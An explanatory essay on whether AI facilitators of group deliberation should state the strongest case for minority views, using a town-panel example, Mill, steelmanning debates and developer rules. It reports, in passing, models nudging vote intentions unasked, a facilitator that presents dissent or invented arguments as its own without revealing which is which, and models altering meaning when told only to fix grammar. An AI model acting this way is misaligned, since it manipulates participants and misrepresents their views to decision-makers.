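# Should AI deliberation assistants articulate the strongest case for outlier views?

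## How AI takes part in group decisions, and what counts as an outlier view

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons within a group before it makes a decision or advises someone else who will. Juries, hiring committees and the citizens' panels that governments convene to advise on policy all deliberate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) adds the condition that members look for a decision they can justify to the people it will bind, which separates deliberation from haggling or a quick show of hands.

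Organisers of group deliberations have begun to use AI facilitators, which are systems that summarise, mediate or contribute arguments while a group deliberates. Anyone who builds one decides, deliberately or by default, how it will treat an outlier view, meaning a position that only one or a few members hold, or that is far from what the others think. The system might leave the view out, or it might write the strongest case for it, stronger than the one its holder made. A council or board that reads only the facilitator's report will see only that version of the view.

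### What an AI facilitator does

Most AI facilitators run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train the model on an enormous body of human writing. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) puts the training text of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at about 500 billion words, or some 56,000 years of reading. Further training then favours the answers that human raters prefer. The trained model can restate an opinion in almost any style, such as a planning officer's or a teenager's. But Sharoff points out that it has no intention of its own to express and no built-in concern for truth. A fluent restatement may therefore still miss what the speaker meant.

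Governments already use such systems, mostly in pilots. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 50 cases from 22 countries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents took part in the first phase of a trial on adult social care, according to *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an article by Demos, the think tank that runs the trial.

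Summarising is one of the most common jobs for AI in group decisions. The British government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months to process, according to a chapter of the same survey, the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. The government's AI unit built a tool called Consult to extract themes from the responses. It sped up the analysts' work in tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, but had trouble identifying themes that were missing. Some systems go further and draft a group statement that all the members are supposed to be able to endorse. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

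Other systems work on the conversation itself. When the Chilean Senate brought 514 citizens together online in 2021 to discuss pensions and healthcare, an AI facilitator named Alice allocated speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that prompts participants more pointedly, using guidelines it develops itself. Under one guideline, it should challenge early remarks like "majority wins" and invite the person who gave way to explain their original view.

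A facilitator can also argue. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combined summaries, nudges to quiet members and a devil's advocate (someone assigned to argue against the group, regardless of their own beliefs). In the experiment, 138 groups of three each had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked, and the group had to pool them to find the right candidate. After each new chat message, a language model scored the three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. If the best one scored above 70, the model wrote it and sent it. The model had no information about which candidate was correct. With the system, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right person, compared with 32.6% without it. Sending the messages to the whole group or privately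 to each member made no difference. Nearly everyone received a summary and most also received a devil's-advocate message, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, sort the ways AI takes part in group decisions into four roles. Moderation enforces the rules of the conversation, for instance by filtering abuse. Facilitation, in their narrow sense, keeps the discussion moving and brings in quieter people. Mediation rephrases and bridges views, sometimes to reach consensus, and debating contributes opinions or awkward questions. Real systems, such as the one Córdova and colleagues built, mix these roles.

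The debating role fits poorly with the older idea of a human facilitator. The OECD defines a facilitator as someone who guides the process without providing content or directing outcomes, whereas a devil's advocate provides content by design. But a system can affect the result without taking a side. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities after five-minute chats. The AI facilitators, which ran on small models that newer ones have since surpassed, did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants liked them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although measured participation was no more equal.

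### The high street

Suppose a town council is considering closing its high street to cars and asks a panel of 12 residents for advice. An AI facilitator reads what the members write and drafts their report to the council. Helsinki did something similar in 2023, when it used an AI image tool to consult residents and businesses about three central streets that it would close to cars for the summer. Twelve is at the top of the ideal range for one facilitated discussion, which the literature reviewed by the OECD puts at 6 to 12 people.

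Eight members favour the closure. Three object for the sake of trade: shoppers who cannot park nearby will, they fear, go elsewhere. The last member writes this:

> It's everybody's road and always has been. The council only looks after it, so how can they shut it when it isn't theirs to shut? And you can't just vote on it, twelve of us or twelve thousand. Nobody would vote on my front door.

It is muddled. A front door belongs to one household and a road to everybody, so the comparison seems to conflict with the sentence before it. But it does claim that the council has no right to close a public road, whatever good might come of it, and none of the other eleven has raised that point.

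### Four kinds of outlier

People use "minority view" and "outlier" for at least four different things: a view that few members hold, one that differs greatly from the others in content, one whose holders have low standing, and one that no one present holds. A view can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

The three who worry about trade are a minority, but the content of their view is close to the majority's, because both camps are asking whether the town would be better off and disagree only about the answer. A member can also vote with the majority for a reason nobody else has. For example, one of the eight might want the cars gone so that the street can host a horse fair again.

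*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has evidence on how far these come apart. Its authors collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each respondent whether his or her opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Separately, they looked for unusual texts. A program turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a formula called the local outlier factor then measured how isolated each opinion was:

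$$\text{score of } x=\frac{\text{average density around the 20 nearest neighbours of } x}{\text{density around } x}$$

Here $x$ is one opinion, and the density at a point is roughly one divided by the average distance to the 20 nearest opinions, so it is higher where opinions are closer together. A score near 1 means that the density at $x$ is about the same as at its neighbours, and a higher score means that $x$ is more isolated than they are. On tariffs, the paper scored supporters, opponents and the undecided separately and took the top tenth of each group, so a person who held the popular position for an unusual reason could count as an outlier.

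The people who felt they were in a minority and the people who wrote unusual things were mostly different people. Of the respondents in at least one of these groups, 9% were in both on tariffs and just under 10% on AI. This overlap is not far above chance. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 tariff respondents were in both groups, compared with about 12 if the groups were unrelated. One respondent gave an unusual answer, praising tariffs for restarting conversations about race, but did not feel in a minority. Another felt alone in thinking that more data was needed, though many others had written the same thing.

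Both measures are imperfect proxies. Respondents who felt outnumbered may not have been, since they had not seen each other's answers. The formula picks up anything rare, whether or not it is dissent, including a person's use of AI to help ferment kombucha.

Whether an outlier view gets a hearing can depend on the standing of the person who holds it. A chief executive who disagrees with nine colleagues will be heard, but a trainee may not be. Lee and colleagues simulated the trainee's situation with 96 people in 24 groups, each made up of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that the seniors' verdict would affect his or her pay. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The seniors had both higher rank and a majority, so it is unclear from this figure how much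 each contributed.

Wording also affects whether an idea is taken seriously. In Sharoff's example, specialists turn "how quickly cracks grow in glass" into "glass crack growth rate", and institutions often do not take an idea seriously until someone has phrased it this way. Contributions from people who don't write in the expected style may be ignored for that reason alone. The member who wrote about the front door has this difficulty in addition to being alone in their view.

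AI-mediated deliberation can work only with the people who show up, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* observes, so it can miss views that nobody present holds. If the closure would send traffic down a parallel road, the households there would be affected but might have no seat on the panel. Their view may be ordinary, and they may outnumber the panellists. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, proposes filling such gaps with language-model agents that argue as members of the affected groups, each from a demographic persona, and giving decision-makers the disagreements that remain. The agents' arguments are a model's estimate of what those people think.

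### Five things to do with an outlier view

The simplest way to treat an outlier view is to leave it out. The report to the council records eight members in favour and three against on grounds of trade, but omits the two sentences about the road. Nobody has to intend this, because two unclear sentences among twelve people's contributions are easy to lose. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* says that every act of compression settles what becomes visible and what disappears.

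The facilitator can instead fold the view into a compromise in which the panel supports a trial closure, with a review of the effect on shops and a check on the council's legal powers. The lone objector may recognise their concern in the legal check, but they objected that the council is not allowed to close the road, and under the compromise it would still do so.

Reporting the view means passing it on in its holder's words or a close paraphrase. The text might read, "One member holds that the council has no right to shut the road, because the road is everybody's and the council only looks after it." Some tools let people check such paraphrases. Participants using Dembrane, a product discussed in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), can challenge the AI's reading of their conversation while they are still in the room. A text can also combine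 a compromise with a report of a minority view. Zaghouani would require every draft group statement to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflict of values that remains.

A facilitator strengthens a view when it supplies better reasons, order or wording than the person who holds it did. The high-street objection might become: "The council holds the road in trust for everyone who uses it, and a trustee cannot take away a right of passage because most of the people it consulted would like that." The person who wrote the original two sentences might be relieved to read this, or might not recognise it as their own view. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a dissenter writes privately to the AI, which rewords the message and presents it to the group as its own opinion.

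Finally, the facilitator can invent a view by raising an objection that no member has made. It might tell the panel that the closure would slow down ambulances, although nobody has mentioned them. The system in *Amplifying Minority Voices* does this too, making up a counterargument when no dissenter has written to it. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the seniors could not tell a colleague's reworded dissent from the machine's own. The designers wanted this ambiguity because it hid the dissenter. The line between strengthening and inventing is not sharp either. When the facilitator strengthens a view, a member does hold the conclusion, but that member may never have thought about trusteeship.

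### Four positions

People hold roughly four positions on how an AI facilitator should treat outlier views. Some think it should state the strongest version of the view (steelmanning), even if the person who holds it put it badly. Others think it should report what dissenters said and add nothing. A third group wants it to find common ground by drafting a statement that as many members as possible, including dissenters, can endorse. A fourth group wants AI to help dissenters make their own case. Like the critics of automated consensus whom Zaghouani summarises, this group also wants dissenters to be able to trace, contest and reshape any account of what they think.

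## The case for stating the strongest version of an outlier view

People who want an AI facilitator to make the strongest case for outlier views worry about groups in which nobody objects. In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser to President Kennedy, had written memos against the plan but said little in the meetings. The psychologist Irving Janis later made the invasion a leading example of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about checking their plan.

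Schlesinger later wrote that he reproached himself for keeping quiet, though he also thought that objecting would have done little more than give him a reputation as a nuisance. That fear keeps many dissenters silent. Those who do speak are often out of practice, because someone who holds a view alone has had few chances to find out which arguments for it work. The eight panellists who want the high street closed can borrow one another's reasons and drop the ones that don't persuade, while the member who wrote about the front door has nobody to practise with.

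So the group may hear only a poor version of the objection, and answering that version settles very little. Suppose one of the eight points out, fairly, that a road is nothing like a front door, and the panel moves on. That argument has failed, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. The panel has not considered whether the council is entitled to close the road, and it may have to do so later, when a resident's solicitor raises the question without the front-door comparison.

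A language model can write the strongest version of an outlier view in seconds. Until recently, a group that wanted this had to find someone with the skill and patience to argue well for a position they might think wrong. A model has learned from the writing of lawyers and philosophers, and can do this for every view on the panel. According to this argument, the facilitator should therefore state the strongest version of each outlier view and let the group respond to it.

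The argument assumes that an objection from a machine helps a group as much as one from a colleague, which only experiments can settle. Language models also produce good arguments easily, which has a drawback. When a person builds a careful case for a view, the effort is some evidence that they saw merit in it. A model will write an equally fluent case for almost anything, so members cannot take good prose as a sign that a view has merit. They have to weigh the reasons themselves, and a panel with one afternoon can do that for only a few views.

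### Mill on hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of unpopular opinions in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He was mainly attacking suppression, whether by law or by public disapproval. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. More often, it contains part of the truth that the popular opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the accepted view against it forget the reasons for that view, and eventually what it means.

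The point about forgetting bears most on steelmanning, because a weak opponent gives people little practice. Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." People who cannot answer the other side's reasons, or do not know them, have no ground for preferring either opinion. They need to meet those reasons "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

Mill also thought that a minority opinion deserves encouragement as well as tolerance, because it risks getting less than its share of attention. He noticed that people with unpopular opinions must word them very carefully to get a hearing, whereas the majority can be rude and still be heard. An AI facilitator that rewords a clumsy objection would reduce this disadvantage.

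But Mill wrote that people must hear opponents' arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them, not only from their own teachers, who present the arguments in their own way and attach refutations. No AI facilitator meets this condition. A language model that writes up the front-door objection is in the teacher's position. It has no stake in the road and will write the majority's case just as readily.

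A few lines later, Mill allows a substitute for real opponents. Where an important truth has none, "it is indispensable to imagine them" and to supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could come up with. Later in the chapter he regrets the loss of Socratic dialogue and medieval university disputations. He wants teachers to find "some contrivance" that makes the difficulties of a question as vivid as if a committed opponent were pressing them, and an AI facilitator could serve that purpose.

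Mill's argument therefore best supports using an AI to argue an opposing view when no participant holds that view. Someone on the high-street panel does hold it, so a panel that followed Mill would first ask that person to explain the objection, then use the AI to add whatever was missing.

Mill seems to have wanted to hear from believers both because they know the best arguments and because people take a view seriously when someone in front of them plainly means it. He complained that second-hand arguments never come into "real contact" with the listener's mind. A well-read model may present the arguments as well as a believer would, but better wording will not make up for the lack of a believer if listeners need to see that the speaker means it.

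### Steelmanning and Rapoport's rules

A steelman is the strongest version of a view. It is the opposite of a straw man, a weak version that a debater sets up because it is easy to refute. The word spread in the early 2010s through the blogs of the rationalist community, a loose network of writers who want to reason more accurately. One of them, Steven Kaas, advised people who cared more about truth than about winning to fix their opponents' arguments.

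Philosophers have an older and more modest rule, the principle of charity. When someone's words allow several readings, the listener should choose the one that makes the most sense. A charitable reading is limited to what the speaker might have meant, whereas a steelman can include reasons the speaker never thought of.

People often mention steelmanning together with "Rapoport's rules", which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) as advice for critics:

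1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the other person.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett named the rules after Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist, and wrote them from memory of an old correspondence. Rapoport had published his own version in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He took the idea of restating the opponent's position from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who suggested that people in a heated discussion should restate the previous speaker's point to that speaker's satisfaction before making their own.

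Only the first rule applies to a facilitator, which has no criticism of its own to deliver. The rule differs from steelmanning in who judges the result. Rogers wanted an accurate restatement and Dennett wanted an improved one, but both let the person who holds the view judge it. Someone writing a steelman needs nobody's approval, so they can end up with whatever version they find easiest to respect. For example, they might turn the front-door objection into a plea for disabled drivers, which the eight would probably find more sympathetic but which doesn't address whose road it is.

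### The strongest case for the lone objector

A good steelman of the front-door message has to keep its central claim, that the council has no right to close the road. It also has to survive the obvious replies. People could still walk down the street, councils make traffic rules all the time, and a front door belongs to one household. It might read like this:

> Everybody has a right to use the high street, including people who aren't on this panel and have never heard of it. The council looks after the road for all of them, so it can mend the surface and set rules such as a speed limit. It can't take the road away from drivers for good, because you can't give away what you only look after. We can't do that by voting either. If eleven of you voted to brick up my front door, the vote would be worthless even if you were right about the benefits, because it isn't your door. The road is everybody's,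 so it takes more than twelve of us to give it up. People could still walk down the street, but I could still climb in at my window, and that wouldn't give you the right to brick up my door. If the council thinks drivers should lose this right, it should put the case to someone independent and let anyone who would lose by it object.

The comparison of a door to a road, which looked like a contradiction, now helps the argument. The two have different owners, but the people voting are not entitled to give up either one. The remark about the window is a reply to the claim that pedestrians lose nothing, and the speed limit example shows how ordinary traffic rules differ from a permanent ban.

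The eight still have a good reply. They could say that a ban on cars is a rule about how to use the road, much like a weight limit, and that everyone can still get to the shops. If the town is in England, they could add that Parliament lets councils ban vehicles from a street, provided they publish the proposal and consider objections. The objection would probably fail as a claim about English law, but it is harder to dismiss as a claim about what a majority may fairly take from everyone else. The panel would now be arguing about fairness instead of about doors.

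The steelman is easier to defend partly because it drops some of what the member said. The member asked how the council could shut a road that "isn't theirs to shut", which seems to rule out any closure. The steelman ends by describing a procedure under which a closure would be acceptable, and the member might not agree to that change.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules on how their models should present contested views, and these rules partly call for steelmanning. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave in political discussions. If a user asks, Claude should provide "the best case for most viewpoints". It should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which a person passes by describing a view they don't hold so well that its holders accept the account as one of their own.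 Anthropic therefore wants the case to be as strong as possible and also recognisable to people who hold the view. These two aims can conflict, as the high-street steelman shows.

When nobody has asked, Claude should be more reserved. It should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but it should not volunteer political opinions and should generally avoid "unsolicited judgment or persuasion". Anthropic has also trained models on character traits, one of which is that it is not the model's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A facilitator more or less does this when it presents eight people with the best case against their plan.

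The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, states that a model should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks for an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The model should write the argument, and it breaks the rule if it refuses and lists the drawbacks of low buildings.

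That version went further than Anthropic's rules in one respect. It required the model to present the strongest arguments for each position on a disputed topic, even when no one had asked for a particular side. But it also required the model to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", so the model might argue the front-door objection well but in only one sentence. It might also omit the objection, because the rule covered "significant views" and one resident's opinion may not count as significant.

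OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, and describes a Spec reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The approach to contested views stayed much the same. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can take a side when someone asks and should otherwise approach questions objectively. The request has to be explicit, and the model should not infer it from what it thinks people want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, had explained that requiring an explicit instruction for a change of stance lets people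 see that it has happened.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, but he quotes a new passage that bears on steelmanning. According to this passage, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. A facilitator that writes a steelman makes a similar decision about what the objector really meant. Under the new text, a model may raise points that a user might accept on reflection, as long as it does not treat its prediction as the user's own decision. Applied to the panel, this would allow the facilitator to offer the objector a stronger version of their view, but not to publish one in the objector's name without asking.

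All these rules describe an exchange between a model and one user. Someone who asks for the best case against their own opinion knows what they are getting and can discount it, but nobody on the panel has asked for this. Eleven people receive an argument from a system they expected to write up their discussion, and the twelfth finds their own message transformed. It is also unclear who the user is, since the members disagree with one another and the council commissioned the report. OpenAI has called the Spec "inherently underspecified", and two careful readers could apply it to this panel differently.

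The organiser can decide this by instructing the facilitator to state the strongest case for every minority view. OpenAI lets developers give such explicit instructions, and Anthropic does not hold customers to its political standards when they build their own products on Claude. But unless the organiser shows panel members the instruction, they may mistake the facilitator's advocacy for a neutral summary.

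### Whether the facilitator takes a side

Critics mainly object that steelmanning turns the facilitator into a participant, which the OECD's definition of the role rules out. It also gives the lone objector a skilled advocate while the other eleven rely on their own words. Some members may trust a supposedly neutral system more than they trust a neighbour.

The facilitator could state the strongest case for each of the three camps, which would put them on equal terms. This would also fit the standard Anthropic uses to test its models, under which a model scores lower if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other only in bullet points. But the report would then consist largely of a machine's arguments, and the council would learn less about what its residents think.

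Some evidence suggests that language models sway people even when nobody has told them to. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several models. The conversations made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", but had not asked them to persuade anyone.

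Stray thinks AI can legitimately change people's minds, depending on how it does so. A developer could train a model until talking to it had no effect on how people intend to vote, but that model would work to stop people from changing their minds, even when they had good reason to. It might hide information from them, and it would have to avoid repeating any good argument. In Stray's view, a better argument may legitimately persuade people, but a system that leaves out key information or perspectives manipulates them. The 2025 version of the Model Spec likewise listed omitting viewpoints among the ways a model can steer a user.

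Defenders of steelmanning can use this to answer the charge that it takes sides. A facilitator that relays an outlier's two muddled sentences, when the others will predictably dismiss them, has in effect helped the majority. Defenders would say that since every choice helps somebody, it is better to help the group see the best objection to its plan.

Mill's reasons are a good reply to anyone who would drop the objection. They are less convincing against a facilitator that reports the objection word for word, because it leaves out nothing the member said. It leaves out only a stronger argument that nobody made, and that counts as an omission only if the facilitator owed the group that argument. Mill's reasons suggest that the group needs the argument, but they do not show that the facilitator must supply it.

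Stray proposes a test of neutrality that gives the holders of a view more control. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Even an excellent steelman would fail this test if the objector disowned it. But the test does not suit a panel of twelve with a lone objector. A side of one can approve only at 0% or 100%, so equal approval above zero requires all twelve members to approve, which gives the objector a veto over the whole report.

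Letting the objector veto one paragraph is easier to defend. The facilitator would show them the stronger version of their view and publish it as theirs only if they accepted it. If they refused, the facilitator could still put the argument to the panel as its own, but it would then be openly taking part in the debate.

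## The case for reporting only what dissenters said

Some people doubt that the facilitator should write a stronger version of the front-door objection, even if only the objector would see it. They think a facilitator may clarify what a dissenter said, such as by fixing the grammar or removing an ambiguity, but may not improve the argument. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the dissenter reading the result. They should respond to a clarification with "Yes, that's what I meant", whereas "I wish I'd thought of that", which is roughly what Dennett hoped to hear, means the facilitator has added something.

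People who favour reporting only what dissenters said object to the assistant adding its own arguments, because nobody authorised it to speak for the dissenter. They also worry that the group will spend its time answering an argument none of its members holds, and that the dissenter will get the credit or the blame for it.

### Permission to speak for someone

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with politicians. The usual starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing as making someone "present again". In its formal sense, representation involves authorisation, which gives a representative the standing to act for others, and accountability, which lets those others call the representative to account. A town councillor gets both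 from elections, but the objector did not choose the AI facilitator and cannot dismiss it.

An objector who joins a panel whose report an AI will write has arguably given permission for the AI to report their views, but arguing their case is a different job. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow their constituents' instructions, from trustees, who use their own judgement. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trusteeship, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. A facilitator that writes a steelman acts like a trustee, because it decides for itself what the objector's case needs. Unlike the objector, however, Burke's voters could remove their trustee, and he gave up the seat six years later when he saw that he would lose.

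Pitkin allows representatives to act independently, without waiting for instructions, as long as the person they represent "does not object to what is done in his name". Dissenters can object only to a text they have seen, so a facilitator that sends its steelman to the council without showing them first fails even this looser test.

Authorisation matters less if the facilitator only describes the objector. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something. A solicitor needs a client's permission to act for them, while a journalist can portray a politician as stubborn without permission but has to be right. A facilitator who prints a steelman as the objector's view does both, advocating for the objector without being asked and probably portraying them inaccurately.

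The facilitator could avoid both complaints by labelling the argument as its own, but readers may ignore the label. In a 2024 book on unelected spokespeople, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin argues that audiences can make someone a representative simply by treating them as one. She calls such representatives "conscripted" if they don't know about the role or don't want it. A councillor who reads that one member objected, and then reads an eloquent paragraph about the road, may well attribute the argument to that member.

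The steelman could also make the objector an unwilling spokesperson for other people. The objector only wanted to say whose road it is, but the steelman defends the rights of everyone who uses the high street, so readers might assume that the objector speaks for the town's drivers. *Representation and Epistemic Violence* (Townsend and Lupin, 2021) discusses people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson although neither they nor the group accept it, sometimes despite repeated protests.

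These arguments don't rule out speaking for others. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself, and offers four practices for judging particular cases. Speakers should question their urge to speak, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and examine the effects of their words. The first three count against an AI facilitator, or against the council that deploys it. For example, the model learned to argue largely from people who write well, and will tend to make the objector sound like them. But the fourth could favour presenting the strongest version of an objection if the council would otherwise ignore it.

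### The iron man

In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) use the term "iron man" for an argument that someone has improved beyond what its author said. They think making one is sometimes a fallacy because, like a straw man, it gives the audience a false picture of the debate.

Their main example is a television interview with Eric Cantor, then a leading Republican in the House of Representatives. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, pointed out that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied it, and his spokesman interrupted to say, incorrectly, that Stahl had her facts wrong. A blogger later defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. That claim was much easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it. Anyone who took it for his view would conclude that Stahl had missed the point, so the blogger's improvement of Cantor's argument turned Stahl's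 into a straw man.

The same could happen on the high-street panel. One of the eight replied that a road is nothing like a front door, which was a fair answer to what the objector had written. If the report then credits the objector with a careful argument about what a caretaker may give away, this generosity by the facilitator makes the other member's reply look unfair.

Aikin and Casey give four signs that iron-manning has gone wrong:

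1. The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
2. Improving and answering it would take more time than there is, when clearer issues are waiting.
3. It encourages the speaker to produce more badly formed arguments.
4. It makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The front-door objection is relevant, and the panel can probably spend a few minutes on it. Encouraging bad arguments is a small risk on a panel that meets once, but members of a committee that meets every month might learn to leave the thinking to the assistant. The harm to earlier critics is the most serious of the four concerns, and it depends on how the report presents the exchange. If the report prints the original message and the reply before any stronger argument, readers can see that the reply was fair.

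These tests would rule out only some steelmen. Aikin and Casey accept that people often get closer to the truth by facing the strongest opponent they can construct. In a later version of the paper, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they use the difference between good and bad iron-manning to mark the limits of open-mindedness.

### People and positions

The rationalist writers who made steelmanning popular have been arguing about it since at least 2016. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, thinks people should mostly try to describe each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, as the Ideological Turing Test requires. What someone believes is a factual question, so replacing their belief with a better one gives the wrong answer. It also makes mistakes harder to notice and learn from.

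Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that the steelmanned versions "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, advised anyone who wants to think up better arguments to do so, but added, "don't drag the other person into it".

Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually cares about the world and only incidentally about what others believe about it. If repairing a faulty criticism of his ideas would expose a real weakness in them, he wants to hear the repaired version. He points out that programmers do this all the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. Addison (2023) has a similar motive in *In favor of steelmanning*. Other people know things that he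 doesn't, and he wants to "steal from them like a greedy man".

A commenter on Davis's post suggests steelmanning when dealing with positions, and describing a view as its holder would when dealing with people, particularly people one wants to persuade or work with. This seems right, and a panel has to deal with both. While the twelve members are working out what to think about the closure, it hardly matters who thought of an argument. But it matters in the report to the council, because the council asked what residents think and could get an argument about public rights of way from its own lawyers.

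A substitute argument can leave the objector unanswered even during the discussion. Suppose the panel refutes the caretaker argument, but the objector never relied on it. They still believe that the council can't shut a road it doesn't own, and nobody has told them why it can. Yudkowsky's advice, which Bensinger also quotes, would prevent this. He says that someone who prefers a different argument for the same conclusion can offer it and ask whether it will do, but must be ready to hear that the original argument matters.

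### A ladder of repairs

A facilitator has several options between copying out the objection and replacing it. Each repair below changes more than the one before.

| Repair | How the objection might then read |
|---|---|
| Quote it | "It's everybody's road and always has been. The council only looks after it, so how can they shut it when it isn't theirs to shut? And you can't just vote on it, twelve of us or twelve thousand. Nobody would vote on my front door." |
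| Tidy the wording | "The road has always been everybody's. The council only looks after it, so it has no right to shut it. A vote can't change that, however many people take part, any more than you could vote on my front door." |
| Supply an implied premise | The tidied version, plus: "If you only look after something, you can't close it to the people it belongs to." |
| Add evidence | All of that, plus: "English law has an old saying, 'once a highway, always a highway'." |
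| Substitute a better argument | "Closing the road would take away a freedom that people have always had, and most of them have had no chance to object. The council has no right to do that." |
| Change the conclusion | "The council should hold an independent hearing before it closes the road." |

Even tidying an objector's words can change their meaning. "Nobody would vote on my front door" has become "any more than you could vote on my front door". The first means that such a vote would be absurd and the second that it would have no force, and the objector may have meant either.

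Language models make bigger errors than this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". The expert's comments may have led the models to go beyond grammar, and these were small models that newer ones have surpassed. Still, a facilitator that edits a dissenter's words should keep the original alongside the edited version.

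The strictest defenders of reporting would only quote. Most would allow tidying, as would Bensinger, who cares about the substance of a view rather than imitating anyone's speech. The implied premise is harder to handle. The objection needs some principle to get from "only looks after it" to "isn't theirs to shut", and more than one would work. The principle could be that a caretaker may never close a road, or that it may if the owners agree. The words "you can't *just* vote on it" fit both. A faithful report can include a premise if the objector's words commit them to it. Here they don't settle the matter, so the facilitator should ask, or print both readings and say that it doesn't know which is right.

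People who favour reporting only what dissenters said don't want the assistant to add evidence, because it can change the objection. Adding the highway maxim, for example, turns a complaint about who owns the road into a claim about English law. The objector never made that claim, and the eight can defeat it by pointing out that Parliament lets councils ban vehicles from streets.

A supporter of steelmanning would say that this was bad evidence and that a competent facilitator would choose better. Supporters are also willing to substitute a different argument, because they want to know whether the conclusion is true, whatever supports it. But they have good reason not to change the conclusion, since a group that hears a different one has not heard the outlier view. This limit is easy to miss, as in the steelman of the front-door message, which ended by allowing a closure.

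### People who are not in the room

A facilitator limited to reporting what people said has nothing to write about those who never spoke. The high street's traffic might move to the parallel road, but the households there left no message to quote.

In KITA AI, the system that Curto and colleagues propose for such gaps, a language model first suggests which groups a policy affects and what each one values, unless the user supplies these. Agents playing the groups then debate. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats unanswered objections as conceded. The final report assesses the proposals under several value systems, including one built on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

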